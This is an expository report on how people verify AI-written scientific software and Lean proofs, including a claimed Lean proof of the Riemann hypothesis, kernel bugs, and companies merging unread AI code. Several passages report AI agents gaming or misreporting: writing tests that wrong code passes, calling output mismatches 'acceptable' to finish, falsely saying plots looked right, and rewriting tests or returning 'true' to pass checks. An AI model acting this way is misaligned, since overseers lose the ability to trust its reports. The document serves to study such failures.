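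HI.SIM needed the least supervision, and people did essentially nothing after framing the task. GPT-5.2 received one prompt asking it to find, implement and measure ways of making the program faster. It cut the running time on a reference workload by 23.72%, and GPT-5.6 later cut it by a further 9.5%. The agent also built its own benchmarks and regression checks. This was less risky than in Schwartz's project, where there were false verifications, because the new output had to match the original byte for byte, and comparing two files leaves an agent very little to interpret. The benchmarks used only four genomes and one pattern of sequencing errors, so other kinds of input could still give different results.

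### Why an old program can replace reading

An older program defines what its replacement must do, including in odd cases that nobody wrote down. It also provides the expected output for any input someone tries. It therefore supports both step 4 of the argument for leaving detail unread, that the request settles everything important, and step 5, that some other check catches departures from the request. If the botanist had asked for a faster version of a script that already handled blank cells properly, the request would not have needed to mention blank cells, provided that the test data contained some.

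Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, is the most open about not reading the code. "I did not review the implementation line by line," he writes, and he had little experience with Rust, so he might not have caught much by reading it. Instead, he ran a standard analysis pipeline with the original tools, ran it again with RustQC, and compared the values, columns, headers and file names. Most of the work of verification remained, because the first version took days and the corrections took another month.

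Checking a program against a reference catches errors only in the outputs someone compares. The published agreement between STAR and its replacement covers five properties of each read, such as its position. When the team ran the new program inside a full pipeline, they found faults outside those five. One added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average quality, and another dropped fields that a later program needed to estimate how active each gene was. At the published rate of disagreement, a run of 100 million single-end reads would also produce 185,000 disagreements. These would matter little if they were spread evenly, but they could distort a result if they were concentrated in a few genes.

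Small or artificial inputs can also mislead. Ewels found many edge cases only in real datasets of realistic size. In the hifiasm project, an agent that saw a small test genome proposed fixing the sizes of data structures to fit that genome. Suyash Shringarpure, who ran the project, kept a larger dataset aside for the final test and then tried the program on human data, where the time saved fell from 25.1% to 14.7%. Overlap counts on the human data differed from the original program's by 43 in 10.77 million.

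The program used as a reference may be wrong. HelixForge replaced BamSurgeon, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA data so that researchers can test whether other software finds them. BamSurgeon left a detectable trace around the mutations, so an exact copy would have reproduced this fault. The team used BamSurgeon for comparison but also checked the inserted mutations against those the team had requested.

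### Where agents' tests and claims misled

James Ferguson, who worked on the STAR rewrite, also used agents to write svb, a library that compresses integers. The agent repeatedly substituted simpler, incorrect methods and wrote plausible tests that these methods passed. An agent that misunderstands a task can put the same misunderstanding into the program and its tests, in which case passing the tests shows only that the two agree. Ferguson could also compare svb's output with existing compressed data, but he credits reading the code at every iteration with catching these mistakes.

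During the HelixForge project, a faulty test led agents to change the main program, which had nothing wrong with it. The test checked for an imbalance in the DNA data and raised a false alarm because of the way it sampled the data. Li and colleagues conclude that people have to review the tests as well as the code, particularly when agents have helped to write both.

The agents' claims to have finished were weak evidence for a slightly different reason. Such a claim is useful only if an agent makes it much less often when the work is wrong. Ewels found that the agent nearly always detected the small differences between its output and the original, but would call them "acceptable" to complete the task. Ferguson's plotting library, kuva, had no reference for whether a plot was readable. Agents would say that a plot looked right when its labels overlapped or part of it was upside down, so people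 inspected more than 900 test plots by eye.

### When the reference ran out

The clearest evidence for external references comes from bayesm, because the same project included work with a good reference and work without one. The package estimates, for example, how strongly different customers prefer different products. GPT-5.2 rewrote the package's standard functions with fairly minimal guidance, often just the word "continue". Each function had an original to match, and the averages agreed within a tolerance the researchers had set in advance. The rewrite took less than five hours of an engineer's time.

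The agents then added two extensions, and both were wrong at first. One was a new version of an existing method called HART. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but a stricter comparison with the original showed that the average differed by more than the tolerance for 11 of the 14 coefficients. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it would stay at 1 even if every prediction were twice as large as it should be.

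The other extension added new *samplers*, programs that explore the plausible values of each unknown quantity by taking steps through them. A sampler should take larger steps for quantities that are more uncertain. The agents' code took smaller steps for them, because it divided 1 by the variance instead of using the variance itself. In the first tests all the quantities were about equally uncertain, and another part of the program corrected the overall step size, so the results looked fine. The sampler failed on a model in which one quantity's range was about nine times as wide as the others'.

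A second bug in the samplers survived the comparisons of averages. The researchers found it with *simulation-based calibration*, which works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" value at random from the range that the model considers possible before it sees any data.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws.
5. Repeat this hundreds of times.

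If the sampler is correct, every rank should appear about equally often. For one quantity the ranks were skewed to one side, which revealed a systematic error in how the sampler chose its path. After the repair, the ranks were consistent with an even spread. The test doesn't require an older program or anyone to read the code, but someone has to know that it exists and recognize when to use it. It is similar to the botanist's made-up file but more thorough, because it uses hundreds of known answers instead of one.

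### New results and rewritten programs

The researchers who wanted new results had to read much more than those who rewrote programs. Schwartz could check parts of his calculation against the simulation and the 1997 result, but he had no way to know in advance what the finished formula should be. Kearns and Roth knew roughly how their proofs should go and had to judge whether each step held. The software teams could usually run two programs and look for differences, so they read code mainly when they had no such comparison, or when it was weak or couldn't explain a failure.

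Part of this difference comes from the tasks. Someone rewriting a program already has the answer, whereas research usually begins because nobody has it. External references are therefore most available for supporting work, such as maintaining and speeding up scientific tools, and become scarcer as an agent's output gets closer to a paper's new claim. Still, new work often contains pieces with known answers. A new formula should reduce to an old one in a special case, and a new statistical method should recover values planted in simulated data. Schwartz used the first kind of check and the bayesm team used the second, and both exposed errors that the agents had missed.

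The models also differed, so the two sets of projects are not a controlled comparison. Ferguson used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and the first pass on HI.SIM used GPT-5.2. Newer models have since overtaken all three. In an earlier attempt to migrate MHCflurry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, its developer ported one component in a week and then gave up. He later blamed the models more than the software around them. Better models may make fewer of the mistakes that Schwartz found and be better at choosing their own checks.

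Brent Pedersen, who worked on cyvcf2, compares AI coding with compilers and thinks it nearly certain that "at some point, we won't read the code", just as programmers now ignore machine code. For now, he wants people to stay involved, partly because building a program helps them understand it. He warns that careless work can pass its tests, do well on benchmarks and still leave the community worse off. His project depended on thorough tests that people had written before the agents arrived, and many scientific programs lack such tests.

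### What the successes leave out

The people who gave these accounts chose which projects to describe. Li and colleagues gathered theirs after the work was over, without a common procedure, and did not reproduce every benchmark. The failed attempt on MHCflurry and some early failures by Ewels appear in the report only because later attempts succeeded. Someone who gave up on an agent would probably never have written a case study, so the eight projects can't show how often such efforts succeed.

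Several authors also had ties to the companies whose tools they used. Both lead authors of the field report work at OpenAI, and three of the eight case studies have at least one author from the company. Schwartz wrote for Anthropic's website, and Kearns and Roth for Amazon's. Pepinsky's account has no such connection, but it is the least detailed. Outside researchers can inspect much of the software, including the STAR rewrite, RustQC and MHCflurry, and rerun the comparisons. HelixForge's code is proprietary, so they can test it only through a hosted service.

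Even a candid author can report only the errors that someone found. Schwartz noticed the terms that three models missed, so he could list them, and a later program exposed the wrong quality scores, so the STAR team could describe them. If other faults remain in these programs or papers, the affected projects have been counted as successes.

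## Machine-checked proofs that no one has read in full

An agent that produces a new result usually has no earlier answer to check it against. This matters less in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language without knowing the result beforehand. As Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), such a proof is worked out from the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. That takes so many steps that people rarely check one by hand. Language models now write millions of lines of these proofs, and in November 2026 experts certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read in full.

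### A three-line proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. This Lean file defines even numbers and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha      -- a is 2 times some m
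  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb      -- b is 2 times some n
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩   -- so a + b is 2 times (m + n)
```

The top line defines *n* as even if there is some *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The statement of the theorem runs from `theorem` to `:=` and means that for any even natural numbers *a* and *b*, *a* + *b* is also even. The three lines after `by` are the proof, and `omega` is a routine that does simple arithmetic with whole numbers.

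Lean expands the three lines into a longer chain of elementary steps and passes it to the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the lines. Leroy described the same arrangement for compilers, in which nobody has to trust the translator if a reliable checker examines each translation.

If the last line used `m + n + 1` instead of `m + n`, Lean would reject the proof. Someone who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Abramov (2025) calls `sorry` a universal proof in *The Math Is Haunted* because it closes any goal. But Lean can list every assumption that a theorem depends on, and a `sorry` anywhere in the proof appears on that list.

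A reader can therefore skip the three lines, because any other proof that the kernel accepted would establish the same theorem. The reader still has to check the definition. Suppose someone deletes `2 *` from the top line, so that a number counts as even if it equals some number. Every number is then even, and the theorem and its proof still compile unchanged. The kernel has made no mistake, but the theorem has become worthless.

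The statement and its definitions are the specification, so they are the parts people have to read. How long this takes depends on how many of the definitions are new. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. If a statement uses only Mathlib's terms, a mathematician who knows Lean may need to read just a few lines.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

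Formal proofs used to take people years. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had written 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the formal proofs made the results more certain but did not establish new ones.

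In April 2026, David Bessis, a former research mathematician, had described a more disruptive "nuclear scenario" in *The fall of the theorem economy*, in which an AI lab spent a few billion dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and produced a Lean proof of 2,000,000 lines within a year. It took about seven months, and the proof was more than eight times as long.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files and about 17 million lines of code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he also posted a four-page note, but that there was no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof took months of repeated work with Claude, guided by Alpöge as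 an expert in the field, rather than a single prompt.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an easier version. Suppose each whole number *x* above 1 had a chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *n* differs from the number this predicts by not much more than √*n*. For *n* = 1,000,000, the prediction is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below √*n* = 1,000.

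### Four questions, answered within a day

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post with four questions to ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a theorem, especially when an AI system wrote the code. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib used the questions as a checklist and reported their answers the day after the release in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

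**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** The theorem they certified is the one that Mathlib calls `RiemannHypothesis`:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. Excluding 1 stops this arbitrary choice from affecting the hypothesis. People had written the statement long before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so nobody had to trust Claude's version of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project behind the statement.

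Checking that the code compiles can be hard for a project of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and got the same exported proof file.

A library of 17 million lines could contain an altered definition that makes the theorem trivial, like the broken definition of even numbers. To check for this, the communities put the intended statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. They used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem proved in Alpöge's library, and the statements matched exactly.

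**Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?** Lean's official kernel accepted the exported proof, as did several other checkers written by different people in different programming languages. The exported file contains only the proof's steps, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere with the checks.

The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Others checked the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge had also proved for a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) covers five theorems, including both versions, and explains why the Lean statements mean what they should. All 175,187 files compiled on servers at the University of Waterloo. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations they rely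 on without finding an error.

The difference between the two hypotheses matters to anyone using the result. Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, but his proof that it always works assumes a generalised hypothesis of this kind, and the ordinary Riemann hypothesis isn't enough. A programmer who now wants to rely on Miller's test can ignore the 17 million lines, but needs to know which theorem they prove.

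Reading the proof for errors would be a poor use of time. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 working years, and would miss some errors, while reading the statement takes minutes.

Torres reports that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within hours, readers told Vakil that AI models had helped them find problems in the argument. Experts could rely on Alpöge's proof before anyone understood it, but they could not yet rely on Masullo's, even though they could read it.

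### When the formal statement is wrong

Buzzard gives a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles in Lean. In it, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. Anyone who tried would find out that something was wrong. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can be proved without revealing the mistake.

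An expert can spot the zeros in Buzzard's example at a glance, but longer statements are harder to check. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, including definitions of exceptional cases called sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully.

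He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes some sense, though it sounds circular. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the classification false and therefore unprovable. A definition that was too broad could still go undetected.

People are not very good at reading formal statements. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers recognised only 49% of the incorrect assertions, and a formal statement is much like an assertion. Mathematicians who specialise in Lean presumably do better, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

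In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, while Buzzard counted 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume that Lean had checked it.

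OpenAI's authors have since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Aaronson likewise notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been wrong. The pattern is encouraging but not very strong evidence yet. Even if retractions were unrelated to Lean, all three would fall among the papers without code about one time in six, and more often if they shared the same error.

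Problems with definitions could become much more common as libraries grow. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, responded to calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably do "lasting damage". Some people have proposed libraries of more than a billion lines. A billion-line library with as many definitions per line as Mathlib would have about 40 million definitions, too many for people to check as carefully as they have checked Mathlib's.

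### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

Many AI-written proofs come in two versions, one in ordinary mathematical prose and one in Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake to trust the prose version just because Lean has accepted the code.

GPT-6 Astra was given a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, along with a wrong proof. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

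Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had shown that a solution can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and it derives its bound differently. The two versions also prove different bounds for a term involving pressure.

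Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatch would hardly matter to someone who needed only that theorem. But another mathematician might use the paper's four-derivative lemma in a new argument, and Lean has not checked that lemma. Anyone who uses steps from the paper still has to read them or find the matching Lean theorem.

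Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof to disagree with the code.

### Bugs in the checker

Every assurance so far depends on the kernel being right. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it with three times itself plus one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

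The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain parameters in a complicated kind of definition, so a meaningless expression could go undetected there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, from which Lean can derive any statement. The developers posted a fix an hour after the bug was reported.

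Nanoda did check the parameters that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version in use had an unrelated bug. The disproof used both bugs by putting an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel didn't check. In the Csmith tests, unrelated compilers never made the same mistake, but those tests used random programs. A proof constructed to get past two checkers can exploit a different bug in each, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the proof is correct. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Lean's was reported, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

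Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean puts too much into its kernel, and that storing whole proofs so that other programs can recheck them is a burden with little benefit. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

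Two days later, however, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. A second checker evidently helps, though it can't guarantee on its own that a proof is correct.

Lean's developers then verified their checkers, as CompCert's developers had verified a compiler. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

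A bug in Lean's compiler could make con-leche misbehave, even though the checker is verified. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, as a checker called con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The two checkers use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. The defence against Thompson's corrupted compiler similarly compares the results of two unrelated compilers.

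Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to get past the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers from other developers to go undetected.

Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly have exploited Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, but he saw no sign that this had happened. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen any AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. Agents do cheat on ordinary tests, however, so it was sensible to prepare for them to exploit Lean bugs unasked.

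What Lean shows on the screen can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in how Lean extracts part of a text to make a nonsensical proof appear with blue check marks. The kernel's rules were not at fault. Rechecking an exported proof with other programs, as the communities did in November, should protect against tricks of this kind.

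### Proofs that people can read

Most machine-checked proofs are more readable than Alpöge's. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. Alpöge worked on all three.

| Result | What people can read |
|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction | A paper written for people, with a Lean version |
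| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | A paper with a clear general strategy, which still needs proper writing, with a Lean version |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | Lean code only |

Lean gives the same kind of assurance for each theorem, but mathematicians can learn much more from the Euler paper than from the code for the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a proof is for

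In March 2026, before most of these results, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked what formal proofs contribute "besides certainty". His post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Purpose of Proofs*, points out that a proof also explains why a theorem is true, and that even a failed proof can lead to new conjectures. He asked whether readers would be satisfied by a Lean proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field, if they couldn't understand it.

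One reader cited an example from a talk by Tao. After his team formalised a proof, someone suggested an improvement to a small step near the beginning, and Lean let them work out the better final result immediately. A programmer gets a similar benefit from changing one line and recompiling. Formal proofs can therefore be useful for more than certainty, even if nobody reads most of the lines. But somebody still had to understand the proof well enough to suggest the improvement.

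Bessis goes further than Fortnow. He quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and argues that theorems mattered partly as evidence of that understanding. People could seldom prove a famous conjecture without inventing useful concepts, so universities could reward theorems and get concepts too. He says the hard part of one of his own papers was finding the right definitions, after which the main theorem took only a few pages. If an AI system can prove theorems without producing concepts that people can use, a theorem is no longer evidence that anyone has understood something new.

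He also has a practical reason to want proofs that people understand. Published mathematics is full of mistakes, he writes, but they can usually be fixed because the ideas behind the proofs are sound. Checking a proof in Lean removes most of the need for this protection against mistakes, but it doesn't help mathematicians apply the proof's ideas to other problems, as they constantly do.

In September, when the Navier–Stokes problem was still open, Tao (2026) raised a related worry in a post on Mastodon. He said that a solution would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know what their fluid simulations can do. The problem mattered more as a source of new mathematics, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could settle it in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". People who know the answer have less reason to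 spend years developing the ideas they would have needed to find it.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss the suggestion that AI might "solve" mathematics as it is said to have solved chess and Go. The comparison leaves out much of what Bessis values, since winning at chess doesn't require anyone to explain why a move was good. Avigad (2026) is more optimistic. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, he argues that AI's success at proving theorems has distracted people from a broader range of things it could do for mathematics.

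The disagreement is partly about how long a proof will stay unreadable. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so specialists should recognise many of its parts. The Lean and Mathlib communities also expect mathematicians to find new ideas in it. Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct those ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years.

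On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released two shorter Lean proofs of the same five theorems. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the other, which is more readable, has about 300,000. Rubinstein reran the checks on the shorter one, and six kernels accepted it in five hours. He didn't need to compare the old and new arguments, because the theorem statements were identical.

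Compressing a proof doesn't necessarily make it easy to follow, and 76,000 lines of dense code may be harder to learn from than a longer explanation. Rubinstein has also used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. By 22 November, the guide had 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses it didn't fully prove. Readers have to rely on the Lean code for some of them.

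## Software teams that ship code unread, and what surveys report

Mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's 17-million-line proof because a kernel had checked every step. Hardly any commercial software comes with a proof like that, but some companies have stopped reading much of their code. They depend on tests, reviews by other models, and being able to undo a bad change quickly.

### Two teams that gave up reading

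The software company StrongDM started a three-person AI team in July 2025 and barred people from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the agents soon found shortcuts. A program containing only `return true` passes any test that only checks for the answer "true". An agent could also rewrite a failing test to match its code.

The team therefore switched to *scenarios*, each of which describes something a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase, much as machine-learning researchers set test data aside. The software runs through the scenarios using imitations of the outside services it depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so the team can try thousands of scenarios an hour without breaking anything real. A language model helps judge the results, and the team tracks what it calls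 satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, gives no figures for defects, outages or security flaws, so the account shows only that a team can work this way. Willison (2026), a programmer who saw a demonstration, places the team at the "Dark Factory" level, where nobody looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no human wrote the tests or built the imitation services either. If the agents misunderstood how Slack handles deleted messages, the program, the imitation Slack and the judge could all contain the same mistake, so satisfaction would stay high.

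OpenAI tried something similar on a product for its own staff. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that three engineers, later seven, directed the company's Codex agent for five months without writing a line by hand. Codex produced about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). People could review these but didn't have to. At ten seconds a line, reading the code once would have taken about 2,800 hours, more than the total hours three people work in five months.

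The engineers put most of their effort into the agent's surroundings:

- Other agents reviewed each change, and Codex revised it until they had no more objections.
- Codex could start the application, operate it through a browser and read its logs, so it could reproduce a bug and confirm that a fix worked.
- *Linters*, programs that enforce rules about code, rejected changes that broke the planned structure. Their error messages explained how to fix the problem.

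The code still became untidy because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones. The team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop" until it wrote down its standards and had agents do the cleaning. People can review most of the agents' cleanup changes in under a minute.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and hundreds of employees have used the product. The post gives no defect rate, and OpenAI sells Codex. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

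### Letting agents approve the safer changes

A comment on OpenAI's post, also titled *Harness Engineering*, suggests that such a system should direct people's attention to where it matters most, and need not eliminate it. Several companies sort changes by risk to do this.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a trial on a codebase that includes the company's website, documentation and sign-up pages. A language model labels each change as high or low risk, and must quote the relevant lines of code before choosing a label. Changes to security, payments or stored data should count as high-risk, and changes to styling or documentation as low-risk. Vercel first ran the model silently, then showed engineers its labels, and finally let low-risk changes merge without human review. It decided beforehand to stop if the share of changes it had to *revert*,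 or undo, rose above three times the usual 1.7%.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Engineers could still ask for a review, so the reviewed changes may have been the trickier ones. With only two reverts, the difference could also be due to chance. If both groups had the same underlying revert rate, Vercel would have expected two or three reverts among the 671 and would have seen none about 7% of the time. The trial is good evidence that skipping review didn't cause a large increase in reverts, but it doesn't show that skipping review made the code safer.

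The company, which sells some of the tools it used, concludes that mandatory review was already "theater" because 52% of reviews had produced nothing. That doesn't quite follow, since even a very careful reviewer would have nothing to say about most changes if most changes were fine. A better argument for the new system is that reviewers reached large, risky changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The classifier still labelled about 8% of security changes as low-risk, although a separate rule requires human review for certain protected files.

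Meta does this on a much larger scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that its system, RADAR, has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. The number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were falling behind. An AI-written change has to pass three checks:

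1. Fixed rules exclude code that falls under financial regulation, among other things, and sources of changes without a good record. For one common type of agent, each set of standing instructions must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes usually qualify.
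3. A language model reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of the change is safe.

Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't measure the effect of its review, and Adams and colleagues don't present them as causal estimates. They give the example of a risk model that places 60% of incident-causing changes in the riskiest 10% of changes. The other 90% would then cause incidents less than a thirteenth as often as that 10%, even if both groups were reviewed in the same way.

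Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39% of human-written ones. Agents were driving over 93% of Intercom's pull requests when the post was published, so the changes people still wrote may have been unusually difficult, which could explain part of the gap. More than 19% of all changes went through with no human reviewer. Agents checked these changes, each looking for a different kind of fault, and large changes had to be broken up. The engineer responsible still had to watch the change go live and be ready to undo it.

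### Outages and what caused them

Major outages that an investigator has traced to unread AI-written code are hard to find. The best-known candidate is a series of failures on Amazon's retail website during one week in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes an internal briefing, obtained by the *Financial Times*, that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer to approve such changes.

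Amazon disputes most of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had no such approval rule. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon attributed the AI-related incident to an engineer who acted on inaccurate information. If so, reading the code more carefully might not have prevented it. Amazon benefits from that explanation, but the briefing's phrase "Gen-AI assisted" is too vague to establish that an agent wrote the faulty code.

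The outages of November 2026 are even weaker evidence. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, notes that nobody has linked AI to the failure of Microsoft's office services on 12 November or to the halt in US flight departures the next day. Each followed a routine change that existing safeguards did not stop. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, attributes some recent outages to patches for security flaws that AI had found, so AI contributed to those outages by giving people more to fix.

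Smaller failures are easier to trace, because public codebases record who made each change. For Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, one example was Firecrawl, a popular open-source project. An agent called Devin had added a function that, in simplified form, looked like this:

```python
async def generate_llms_text(self, url, max_urls=None):
    return await self.async_generate_llms_text(
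        url, max_urls=max_urls, cache=cache)
```

The function crashed whenever anyone called it because nothing defined `cache`. A single test or a careful reader would have exposed the bug, but no maintainer fixed it for 42 days. In a Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot wrote code that built a database query directly from text a user could supply, which might have let an attacker run commands on the database. That flaw lasted several weeks. Ordinary users would have had no reason to notice it, since the query worked.

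### Following the code after release

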